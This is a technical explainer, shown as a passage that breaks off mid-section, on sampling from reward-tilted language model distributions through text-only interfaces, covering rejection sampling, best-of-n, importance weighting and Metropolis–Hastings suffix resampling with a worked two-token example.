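# Sampling from reward-tilted language model distributions through a text-generation interface

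## What is being sampled, and with what access?

A language model assigns probabilities to text and ordinarily answers a prompt by drawing a response at random according to those probabilities. Reward-tilted sampling adds a scoring function, the reward, which rates each complete response. The sampler then produces high-scoring responses more often than the model alone would, though the model's own probabilities still affect how often each response appears. Developers who train chat models on human preferences often aim for the same reweighted distribution by changing the model. Reward-tilted sampling instead leaves the model unchanged and uses extra computation on each prompt. The distribution is simple to define but hard to sample exactly, especially when the sampler can only request text from the model.

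### Left-to-right generation

A model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ is therefore a product:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

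Most services adjust the next-token probabilities before drawing a token. The most common adjustment is the sampling temperature τ. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on sampling machine translations, gives the usual formula, in which each next-token probability is raised to the power 1/τ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A low τ favours the most likely tokens. Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. The base model, written p(y|x), is the distribution after all such adjustments.

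### The reward and the tilt

The reward r(x,y) is a number attached to a complete response. It usually comes from a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer, but a test suite for code or a translation-quality metric will do as well. The tilted distribution multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its reward:

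π(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive constant β sets how strongly the reward affects the distribution. If one response scores β higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, about 2.72. When β is very large, the tilted distribution is close to the base model, and when β is close to zero, nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring responses that the base model can produce.

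The convention for β varies across the literature. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both multiply the reward by β, so a large β in these papers means a strong tilt. Many papers also call β a temperature, although it is unrelated to the model's sampling temperature.

In an example small enough to check by hand, each response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second is a or b with probability 0.5 each, regardless of the first. The reward divided by β is 0 for Aa and Ba, 1 for Ab, and 3 for Bb.

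| Response | Base probability p | r/β | exp(r/β) | p · exp(r/β) | Tilted probability π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 0.45 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.165 |
| Ab | 0.45 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.223 | 0.448 |
| Ba | 0.05 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| Bb | 0.05 | 3 | 20.086 | 1.004 | 0.368 |

The fifth column adds up to Z, about 2.728, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The total probability of responses that begin with B rises from 10% to about 39%. Bb becomes seven times as likely but is still second to Ab. Ab scores lower, but the base model generates it nine times as often as Bb.

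With the same rewards, B's share of the tilted distribution falls from 39% to about 19% if β doubles and rises to about 84% if β halves. Sampling settings can have a similarly large effect. If the reward and β stay fixed but the sampling temperature drops from 1 to 0.5, the base model starts with A 98.8% of the time, and B's share falls from 39% to under 7%. Truncation can also remove B from the options for the first token, in which case Bb has probability zero under both the base model and the tilted distribution, however high its reward.

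### Why the exponential?

Multiplying by exp(r/β) looks like one choice among many. The justification is that the resulting distribution solves a particular optimisation problem exactly. Take any candidate distribution q over responses. Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model is

KL(q‖p) = sum over y of q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )

In words, draw responses from q, ask how many times likelier q makes each of them than p does, and average the logarithm. The divergence is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q ever generates something that p cannot. Now score q by its average reward, minus a charge of β for each unit of divergence:

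J(q) = (average of r under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

Taking logarithms in the definition of π and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x)/p(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). Put this in place of r in J(q), and the two terms that contain p cancel:

J(q) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q‖π)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β · log Z(x). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof in almost the same notation. The only condition is that Z must be finite, as Dymetman (2026) explains in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, which is always true when the reward is bounded above.

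In the example, with everything in units of β, the base model has an average reward of 0.6 and no KL penalty, so its score is 0.6. A distribution that always answers Bb has a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 20, or about 2.996, so its score is only about 0.004. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.553 and a penalty of 0.550, so its score is 1.003, which is log Z.

By the last formula, a sampler whose output follows any distribution q falls short of the maximum of J by exactly β · KL(q‖π). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat maximising J at test time and sampling approximately from π as the same problem.

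This mathematics is not new. Dymetman traces the exponential form to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and to control theory in the 2000s. He remarks that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. J is the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind many chat models.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why a penalty for divergence is useful even if the reward measures what people want. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search. They concede that somebody who wants a translation or a summary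 may care only about the one best output, but reply that a full distribution also carries information about uncertainty, and that the single most probable output of a language model is often a poor one.

The same paper interprets the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The evidence must not exceed one to be a probability, so the paper assumes that rewards are never positive. This assumption matters little, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not π. In the example, subtracting 3 from each value of r/β and exponentiating gives the probability that a hypothetical judge approves each response, which is 1 for Bb, 0.135 for Ab, and 0.050 for each of Aa and Ba. The judge approves 13.6% of the base model's responses, and Bb makes up 0.05/0.136, or 36.8%, of those, which equals its tilted probability. *Sample,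 Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses the same interpretation, with human preference for the response as the event.

For Korbak and colleagues, the most useful feature of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can fail without the other. A sampler may approximate π poorly, or it may sample from π exactly while the reward used to define π is a poor measure of quality.

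### The sum over all futures

The table has four rows. A table for 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, and each row would need its own call to the reward function.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no general shortcut is to be expected for models whose next token may depend on everything before it, although one exists for simpler models whose next token depends only on a bounded summary of the past. The proof concerns conditioning, where the sampler must keep only sequences that have some property as a whole. This is the extreme tilt, with reward zero for sequences that have the property and minus infinity for the rest. The construction takes a logical formula in k true-or-false variables and builds a model that first generates a random bit for each variable. If the bits satisfy the formula,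 the sequence ends there; otherwise the model adds one more symbol before ending. The normalising constant for conditioning on the shorter length is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵏ. Computing it would therefore give the number of solutions of an arbitrary formula, and this counting problem is #P-hard, with no known efficient method.

This is a worst case for exact computation, and an ordinary prompt with an ordinary reward model may well be easier. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, so one can also estimate it from a sample, but the estimate is poor if rare responses contribute much of the average (in the example, 5% of the draws account for 37% of Z). Comparing two responses does not require Z, because it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. For instance, Ab is 9 · exp(1 − 3), or 1.22, times as likely as Bb under the tilt. Metropolis–Hastings,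 the accept-or-reject method at the centre of this subject, works entirely through such ratios.

Another way to sample from π is to adjust the probability of each token during generation. Rohatgi and colleagues give the exact rule, which multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by V and then rescales. V is the expected value of exp(r/β) when the base model completes the response after that token. In the example, V is 1.859 after A and 10.543 after B, so the weights for the first token are 0.9 · 1.859 = 1.673 for A and 0.1 · 10.543 = 1.054 for B. Rescaling them again gives B a probability of about 39%.

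This is easy with four responses, but with real text V is a sum over all futures of the current prefix, like Z, and it equals Z when the prefix is empty. In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the rule for rewards that add up token by token, and they call the missing factor a future correction. A sampler that omits this factor and reweights each token only by the reward that token earns is exact only at the last token. In the example, all of the reward arrives with the second token, so local reweighting leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged and B stays at 10%. After a B, the sampler correctly picks b 95% of the time, but Bb ends up with 9.5% instead of 36.8%.

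Conditioning on the beginning of a response avoids this difficulty. Pachet and Roy note that it takes no extra work, because the model can start from that beginning and continue, whereas fixing the ending requires looking ahead over every possible middle. Sampling methods that have only text to work with rely heavily on this asymmetry.

### Four levels of access

How much of this is practical depends on the access one has to the model. With the weights, any approach is possible, including training a new model to approximate π for all prompts at once. Faria and Smith list three drawbacks of such training: fine-tuning a large model is expensive, a model trained to serve every prompt approximates the target less well on any particular one, and the training fixes one notion of what people prefer.

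The next level of access below the weights is log-probabilities, the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. They let a user compute p(y|x) for a response the service has just generated, or reweight the candidates for the next token. The algorithms of Rohatgi and colleagues assume roughly this level of access. They draw next tokens from any prefix, look up the probabilities of those tokens, and use an approximate V.

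However, log-probabilities are often unavailable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, typically for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented maximum of 20 for the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek interfaces, which excludes most of the vocabulary. Access seems to be decreasing. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer families of closed models increasingly restrict log-probabilities, and that the newest release in several of these families does not offer them. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, supported parameters differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs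 support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a contributor quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

The third level is prefix continuation, where the user supplies the start of a response and the model samples the rest. This permission is separate from access to log-probabilities, since a chat service may report probabilities for its own output but not allow users to supply a partial response. The rules vary by provider. At the fourth level, the user can only send a prompt and receive a complete response. This is enough for best-of-n, which draws many responses and keeps the best. A text-generation interface, meaning access to sampled text without weights or probabilities, may offer only complete responses or also allow prefix continuation.

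In principle, a user who sees only text can estimate next-token probabilities by sampling repeatedly from the same prefix and counting how often each token comes next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this method to detect whether one model derives from another. A rough ranking of the probabilities is enough for that purpose, and the experiment drew at most 16 samples per prefix. The method is nearly useless for estimating the probability of a whole response. With 16 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1/16, and the estimate for a response of several hundred tokens is the product of several hundred such estimates, so it is zero if even one of the response's tokens never appeared in the samples for its prefix.

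Someone with only the last two levels of access typically rents a closed model and owns a private reward. For example, a company may have trained a reward model on its customers' ratings, or it may have a set of tests that it does not want to share. The company cannot fine-tune the model without the weights, nor can the provider do it for them without seeing the reward. Faria and Smith designed their method to need only prefix continuation. They say it would work with closed models through an API, although they ran experiments only on open-weight models.

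A user can sample from the tilted distribution without being able to look up p(y|x), because the model's samples already follow p(y|x) and the user can compute the remaining factor, exp(r/β). In the two-token model, for example, Bb turns up in 5% of the draws even though the user never sees the number 0.05. Faria and colleagues consider two targets in *QUEST*, and their main one is proportional to exp(r/β) alone. Sampling from that target does require log-probabilities, because the sampler has to undo the model's own preferences among responses.

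## What can be done with independent responses alone?

The least demanding way to use a text-generation interface is to send the same prompt n times and score the n complete responses. This needs no prefix continuation, and all the calls can run in parallel. The methods below differ in how they use the scores. Only rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution, and it requires some information about the reward in advance.

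### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling requires an upper bound R on the reward. The sampler draws a response y from the base model, computes its reward r(x,y), and accepts y with probability exp((r(x,y) − R)/β). It repeats this until it accepts a response, which it outputs.

In each round, the chance of drawing y and then accepting it is p(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − R)/β). This equals π(y|x) times the factor Z(x) · exp(−R/β), which does not depend on y, so the accepted responses follow π exactly. That factor is also the overall acceptance rate, so the average number of draws per accepted response is its inverse, exp(R/β)/Z(x). If some response attains the ceiling R, this average equals the largest value of π(y|x)/p(y|x), known as the coverage coefficient.

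In the two-token example, the ceiling on r/β is 3, and the sampler accepts each response with the same probability that the hypothetical judge in the Bayesian reading of the tilt approves it. Its acceptance rate is therefore 13.6%, so it needs 7.4 draws on average. The number varies a good deal between runs, and about one run in twenty needs more than 20 draws.

A ceiling that is too high leaves the output distribution unchanged but wastes draws. Each extra β of slack multiplies the expected number of draws by e, so a ceiling of 5 in the example means 54 draws instead of 7.4. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyzes the same problem for a sampler that applies the accept-or-reject test at every step of generation. If we know only that rewards divided by the tilt constant lie between −B and B, the bound on the expected number of proposals per step is e²ᴮ.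 Halving the tilt constant doubles B and squares this bound.

Even with a perfect ceiling, the number of draws needed depends on how rare the favoured responses are. In the example, halving β raises the coverage coefficient from 7.4 to 16.8, and it can never pass 20, because the base model produces Bb once in 20 draws on average. Real responses can be far rarer. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with a target that excludes every string containing c. The coverage coefficient is (3/2)ᴴ for strings of length H, or about 4 · 10¹⁷ for 100 letters, even though each letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c. Testing each token as it appears would avoid most of these draws, but it requires a score for unfinished text.

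### When the ceiling is a guess

Unlike a test suite, a trained reward model usually has no known top score. A bound on the coverage coefficient can then replace the ceiling on the reward. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the user must supply a tolerated error δ and a number M at least four times the coverage coefficient. The sampler first makes 4M · log(4/δ) draws to estimate Z as the average of exp(r/β). It then accepts each further draw with probability exp(r/β) divided by the product of M and that estimate, and gives up after another 4M · log(4/δ) draws. The output is within δ of π in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. Not knowing the ceiling requires many extra draws in the example: with δ at 1% and the smallest permitted M, the sampler uses about 706 draws to estimate Z and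 then about 29 more, on average, to find a response to accept.

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more relaxed method called quasi-rejection sampling. The user guesses a ceiling on the reward, and the sampler always accepts a response whose reward exceeds it. When the proposals come from the base model, the sampler draws exactly from a tilted distribution in which every reward above the guess counts as equal to the guess. The total variation distance between this distribution and π is at most the probability under π of responses with rewards above the guess.

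Suppose the guess for r/β in the example is 2. The acceptance rate rises to 28%, so the sampler needs 3.5 draws instead of 7.4, but Bb's share of the output falls from 37% to 18%. The actual distance from π is 0.19, below the bound of 0.37. A higher guess brings the output closer to π but requires more draws. The method also works where no ceiling exists. Eikema and colleagues target a Poisson distribution with mean 11 using draws from one with mean 10. The ratio of the probabilities grows without limit, but they get within 0.0001 of the target at an acceptance rate of 25%.

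Draws from the base model can be used to estimate both the acceptance rate and the distance from the target, which is an advantage over methods that offer no such check. But the estimates reflect only the responses that were drawn, so if no Bb appears among them, a guess of 1 will look perfect.

Much of their paper is about finding a better source of proposals than the base model. They required GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to mention the word "Wikileaks", which it does in about one in 10,000 responses. Filtering its output gives exact samples but discards almost every response. Proposals from a prompt that already mentions Wikileaks, or from a fine-tuned model, satisfy the condition much more often. But the acceptance test must then correct for the difference between the proposal distribution and the base model's, which requires the probability of each response under both. A text-only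 interface doesn't provide these probabilities, and the correction is unnecessary only when the proposals come from the base model itself.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no ceiling, no β and no second round, and the number of responses is fixed in advance. In the example, it returns Bb whenever Bb is among the n responses, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.37 at n = 9 and 0.96 at n = 64.

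No single n reproduces the whole tilted distribution. Best-of-9 matches it on Bb, which has probability 0.37 under both, but returns Aa or Ba only if all nine draws are Aa or Ba. That happens 0.2% of the time, whereas the tilted distribution gives those two responses 18% between them. Matching that 18% would take an n between 2 and 3, and then Bb would appear less than 15% of the time.

The mismatch arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If Bb's reward rose from 3 to 30, best-of-n would behave the same, while the tilted distribution would put nearly all its probability on Bb. Under strong assumptions about how rewards are distributed, Faria and Smith derive a β for which the two roughly agree, but that β changes with n.

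Randomising n can help when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With uniform rewards, the chance that no draw exceeds t is exp(−μ(1 − t)). This matches the exponential tilt, except for the small chance e^(−μ) that n is zero. Rewards in the running example are far from uniform, and best-of-Poisson fails there in much the same way as best-of-n. A μ that gives Bb its 37% leaves Aa and Ba with about 1%.

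### Importance weights

Importance weighting keeps the whole list and gives response i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / (exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(rₙ/β))

The responses are already drawn from p, so each weight needs only the factor exp(r/β), divided by the sum of these factors over all n responses instead of by Z. To obtain one response, the user picks from the list at random with these weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this procedure, called soft best-of-n sampling. With n = 1 it returns an ordinary base-model response, and as n grows the distribution of its output approaches π.

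The paper proves that for bounded rewards the KL divergence from π shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also proves that, when some response attains the top of the reward range, the average reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by a fraction of at most (C − 1)/(C − 1 + n), where C is the coverage coefficient. For the example, this bound is 41% at n = 9 and 9% at n = 64. The true shortfall at n = 64 is about 4%. Without a bound on the reward, the guarantee weakens to a rate of 1/√n.

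The table compares the methods on the example.

| Method | Draws | Aa or Ba | Ab | Bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling (exact) | 7.4 on average | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| Quasi-rejection, ceiling 2 | 3.5 on average | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| Best-of-9 | 9 | under 1% | 63% | 37% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | under 1% | 4% | 96% |
| Weighted pick from 9 | 9 | 24% | 53% | 23% |
| Weighted pick from 64 | 64 | 19% | 46% | 34% |

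Rejection sampling looks best in the table only because the ceiling is assumed to be known. The weighted pick works without knowing the ceiling and always returns a response within its budget. If the user draws too few responses, its output is biased towards the base model, so the tilt is weaker than intended.

### Effective sample size

A list of weighted responses usually represents π less accurately than an equally long list of true samples from π, since a few responses may have most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For n responses, it is n when the weights are equal and close to 1 when one response has nearly all the weight.

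For large n, the effective sample size is n divided by the average of π(y|x)/p(y|x) over responses drawn from π. In the example this average is 3.2, so 100 draws from p are equivalent to about 31 samples from π. Halving β raises the average to 14.2 and reduces the effective sample size to about 7. The average is at most the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, and can be much smaller.

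A low effective sample size at least gives a warning. It is more dangerous when good responses are so rare that none has been drawn, because the effective sample size can then be high. In the example, 20 draws have a 36% chance of missing Bb. When that happens, the remaining responses have similar weights and the effective sample size is about 16, even though Bb should have 37% of the probability. If Bb appears once, the effective sample size drops to about 6.

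If a response is as rare as GPT-2's mentions of Wikileaks, 1,000 draws will contain none about 90% of the time, and reweighting cannot add one. This is Faria and Smith's main objection to importance weighting. The method converges to the right answer with enough computation, but it doesn't use earlier draws to steer later ones towards better text.

### From many responses to one answer

Often the user wants one good answer rather than a random sample. If responses end in short answers that can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, majority voting returns the most frequent one. This ignores the reward when the responses are drawn from the base model. Weighted voting sums exp(r/β) over the responses that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. As n grows, the returned answer becomes the most probable final answer under π.

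If the second letter in the example is the answer, majority voting is equally likely to pick a or b, because the base model is split evenly between them. Weighted voting picks b, which has 82% of the tilted probability. If the first letter is the answer, both kinds of voting pick A, which still has 61% under the tilt, but best-of-n with a large n returns Bb and so answers B. Voting combines evidence from many moderately good responses, whereas best-of-n uses only the response with the highest score. Which method is right depends on how far one trusts the reward at the top of its range.

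Essays and translations rarely agree word for word, so counting identical answers is useless. Minimum Bayes risk selection replaces the count with a similarity score u(y,y′) and chooses the response with the highest average similarity to samples from π:

ŷ = the y in the list with the largest average of u(y,y′), where y′ follows π

The average uses the importance weights if y′ comes from independent base-model draws, and equal weights if a sampler has produced the list directly from π. Faria and Smith point out that voting is the special case in which u is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise. For open-ended text they use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. A list of n responses needs about n² comparisons, but these take little compute compared with generating the text.

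The result is the most typical of the good responses, as measured by u. It is no longer a sample from π, and repeating the procedure with large lists keeps returning the same answer or very similar ones.

### How well can any of this work?

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the best true quality obtainable from independent draws and an imperfect reward model. The analysis fixes a prompt and assumes that the user cannot observe the true reward, and that both the true reward and the reward model's scores lie between 0 and a known maximum. The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the true reward and the score over the base model's responses. The paper measures how far an algorithm's average true reward falls below that of some good distribution π*, which need not be the tilted one. The difficulty of reaching π* is captured by its average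 coverage C, the average of π*/p over responses from π*, which also governs the effective sample size.

Their first result is a limit on every algorithm. However much it computes, there are cases in which it falls short by at least a quarter of √C · ε. For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most of the order of

C/n + √n · ε

for a maximum reward of 1, leaving out logarithms. The first term shrinks as more draws make a good response likelier to be on the list. The second grows, because more draws also give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. The best compromise has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case best-of-n can do no better.

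With C = 64 and ε = 0.001, again ignoring constants, the best n is about 1,600 and the shortfall is about 0.04, five times the limit of 0.008. If the largest ratio π*/p is also 64, and not just the average, best-of-n roughly reaches the limit with on the order of 64 draws. The largest and average ratios are equal when rewards are pass/fail and π* is the base model restricted to correct responses, because the ratio is then the same for every correct response.

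Huang and colleagues close the gap with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which also needs only sampled text and rewards. It estimates a threshold λ from a batch of draws and then uses rejection sampling to target a distribution proportional to p(y|x) · max(0, r − λ). This weight grows linearly with the reward, while the exponential tilt's weight grows exponentially. In the running example, with β unchanged, the target gives Bb a probability of 17% and its largest ratio to p is 3.4. Halving β raises that ratio to 5.6, compared with 16.8 for the exponential tilt. The algorithm attains the limit with about √C/ε draws, or 8,000 for the figures above. Huang and colleagues fault the exponential tilt because rejection sampling from it can take a number of draws exponential in 1/β, and because in some cases no choice of β attains the limit.

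These results depend heavily on how one measures error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error is the wrong measure (Block is an author of both papers). Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons, which may carry no information about a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure a reward model by how often it misjudges which of two base-model responses is better, and they measure success by win rate, the chance that the output beats a fresh base-model response. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, though too large an n still does harm. The linear target can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant of best-of-n that they propose.

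The win-rate criterion seems closer to how developers evaluate chat models, and the squared-error criterion makes more sense when the size of the reward is meaningful, as with a measured cost. Neither criterion measures how closely a sampler matches π.

For sampling from π, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound that leaves little room to improve on rejection sampling. Their base model writes strings of random bits. A randomly chosen fraction 10/C of the strings has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and β is set so that exp(1/β) = C. Under π, the rewarded strings then have a total probability of more than 90%. An algorithm that checks at most C/40 strings has at least a 75% chance of finding none with reward 1. It then cannot distinguish this problem from one where every reward is zero and the correct output is a uniformly random string. Any accurate sampler therefore needs at least on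 the order of C reward evaluations, where C is the largest coverage coefficient the problem allows.

The bound applies equally to methods whose draws are not independent, such as one that keeps part of a response and regenerates the rest, because the rewarded strings are scattered at random and finding one does not help locate another. Good answers to a real prompt are seldom scattered like that. Two good proofs may share their opening steps, and a sampler can reuse those steps when it regenerates the rest, whereas independent draws start from the beginning each time.

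## How does accept/reject sampling work without probabilities?

A sampler can reuse part of an earlier response by running a Markov chain, a sequence of random states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here each state is a complete response, and at each step the sampler either moves to a new response or keeps the current one. If the moves follow the right rule, the share of steps spent at each response approaches that response's tilted probability. Metropolis–Hastings, introduced in papers from 1953 and 1970, is such a rule. It normally requires probabilities that a text-generation interface does not return, but they all cancel for one way of proposing new responses.

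### Detailed balance

P(y→y′) is the probability that a chain at response y is at y′ one step later. Suppose a very large number of chains run side by side, with a fraction π(y|x) of them at each response y. The chains keep moving, but the fractions stay the same if every response gains as many chains as it loses at each step. π is then a stationary distribution of the chain.

The easiest way to guarantee this is to make the traffic balance between every pair of responses separately:

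π(y|x) · P(y→y′) = π(y′|x) · P(y′→y)

This condition is called detailed balance. The left side is the fraction of all chains that move from y to y′ in one step, and the right side is the fraction that move from y′ to y. Summing both sides over every y shows that π is stationary. The left side becomes the fraction of chains at y′ after the step, and the right side becomes π(y′|x), because the probabilities of all possible next states for a chain at y′ add up to one.

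### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The sampler starts from a proposal, a rule that generates a candidate y′ from the current response y with probability q(y′|y). Moving to every candidate would usually give the wrong stationary distribution. Metropolis–Hastings therefore accepts the candidate only with probability

α = min{ 1, π(y′|x) · q(y|y′) / ( π(y|x) · q(y′|y) ) }

and otherwise stays at y and counts y again. The flow from y to y′ is the fraction of chains at y, times the probability of proposing y′, times the probability of accepting it:

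π(y|x) · q(y′|y) · α = min{ π(y|x) · q(y′|y), π(y′|x) · q(y|y′) }

Swapping y and y′ doesn't change the right side, so the flows in the two directions are equal and detailed balance holds. The rule rejects just enough proposed moves in the direction with the larger flow to bring it down to the smaller one.

The acceptance probability depends on the tilted distribution only through a ratio, so the normalising constant Z(x) cancels. The base model's probabilities p(y|x) and p(y′|x) remain, and the proposal q usually contains further model probabilities. None of these are available through a text interface. The solution is to choose a proposal whose unknown probabilities cancel those in the target.

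The simplest such proposal ignores the current response and asks the base model for a fresh one. This gives a whole-response chain, with q(y′|y) = p(y′|x). Writing r and r′ for the rewards of y and y′, the ratio inside the rule is

p(y′|x) · exp(r′/β) · p(y|x) / ( p(y|x) · exp(r/β) · p(y′|x) ) = exp((r′ − r)/β)

The base probabilities cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the acceptance ratio. The chain always accepts a response that scores higher than the current one, and it accepts one that scores β lower with probability 0.37. It must accept some worse responses to sample from π, because a chain that accepted only improvements would get stuck at the highest-reward response it could find. The whole-response chain is valid and needs only complete responses, but it still generates every candidate from scratch.

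### Resampling the suffix

Suffix resampling keeps the beginning of the current response and regenerates the rest with the base model. This requires prefix continuation. One step from a response y of length |y| goes as follows.

1. Choose a cut point i at random from 1 to |y|, with equal probability.
2. Give the base model the prompt and the first i − 1 tokens of y, and let it sample the rest. The result is the candidate y′.
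3. Compute the reward of y′.
4. Accept y′ with the probability derived below, or else stay at y.
5. Record the current response, whether or not it has changed.

To derive the acceptance probability, call the kept prefix s, the old suffix u and the new suffix v, so that y is s followed by u and y′ is s followed by v. Left-to-right generation splits the probability of each response at the cut:

p(y|x) = p(s|x) · p(u|x,s)

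p(y′|x) = p(s|x) · p(v|x,s)

In the ratio of tilted probabilities, Z(x) and the shared factor p(s|x) cancel:

π(y′|x) / π(y|x) = [ p(v|x,s) / p(u|x,s) ] · exp((r′ − r)/β)

Now consider the proposal. Let c(i|y) be the probability of choosing cut point i when the current response is y. To go from y to y′, the sampler has to choose i and the model has to generate v. To return, the sampler has to choose the same i from y′ and the model has to generate u. The ratio of the return probability to the forward probability is therefore

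[ c(i|y′) / c(i|y) ] · [ p(u|x,s) / p(v|x,s) ]

The second bracket is the inverse of the model probabilities in the target's ratio. Multiplying the two lines together removes every probability that comes from the model:

α = min{ 1, exp((r′ − r)/β) · c(i|y′) / c(i|y) }

This is the general form for any rule for choosing cut points. With a uniform choice, c(i|y) is 1/|y| and c(i|y′) is 1/|y′|, which gives

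α = min{ 1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · |old| / |new| }

The user knows both rewards and both lengths, which are all the acceptance rule needs. Faria and colleagues derived the general form in 2024, and Faria and Smith used the uniform version in 2025. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) works through the same algebra for an arbitrary regeneration rule before substituting the base model, which shows that the cancellation depends on this substitution.

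If y and y′ agree on their first ten tokens, the chain can move from one to the other through any of the first eleven cut points, so the full probability of proposing y′ is a sum over all of them. The sampler does not need to compute this sum, because the flows balance for each cut point separately and therefore also balance in total.

The general form allows cut points that depend on the response, provided that the user can compute the ratio in both directions. Suppose a sampler that cuts only in the first half of a response cuts a 100-token response at position 45, and the new response has 80 tokens. The sampler could never choose position 45 from the new response, because half of 80 is 40. The return probability is therefore zero, and the sampler must reject the candidate however high its reward is. If all responses have the same length and the choice is uniform, the factor is always one,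 as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) notes for an earlier sampler. The factor is also one for a sampler that always cuts at position 1, which is the whole-response chain.

With a uniform choice, each step regenerates about half of the response on average. Faria and colleagues count (T + 1)N/2 generated tokens for a chain with T states of N tokens each, including the full first response. A chain of 128 states of 100 tokens therefore takes 6,450 tokens, compared with 12,800 for 128 independent responses. However, the steps have to run one after another, while independent draws can run in parallel.

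### The length ratio

Suppose the current response has 120 tokens and the candidate has 80. The length ratio multiplies the acceptance probability by 120/80 = 1.5, up to a maximum probability of one. This corrects a bias toward long responses. The sampler chooses a given cut point with probability 1/120 from the current response and 1/80 from the candidate. The return move is therefore 1.5 times as likely to start at the right cut point, so the forward move needs a higher acceptance probability to balance it.

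If the sampler omitted the ratio, the chain would still satisfy detailed balance, but its stationary distribution would be proportional to |y| · π(y|x) instead of π(y|x). A 120-token response would then appear 1.5 times too often relative to an 80-token one.

The length correction matters little when the reward differences are large. A correction factor of 1.5 has the same effect as an extra reward of 0.41β. A candidate that scores β lower than the current response has an acceptance probability of 0.37 if the lengths are equal and 0.55 if the length falls from 120 to 80. If the rewards are equal and the length rises from 80 to 120, the acceptance probability is 2/3.

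The length is the number of tokens the sampler could have chosen as cut points. If responses end with an end marker, it is simplest to count the marker too. A new response then always has at least i tokens, even when the model stops immediately after the prefix, so the return move is always possible.

### A check on the two-token example

In the running example, every response has two tokens, so the length ratio is one. Half the time, the sampler cuts at position 1 and regenerates everything. Otherwise, it keeps the first letter and draws a new second one.

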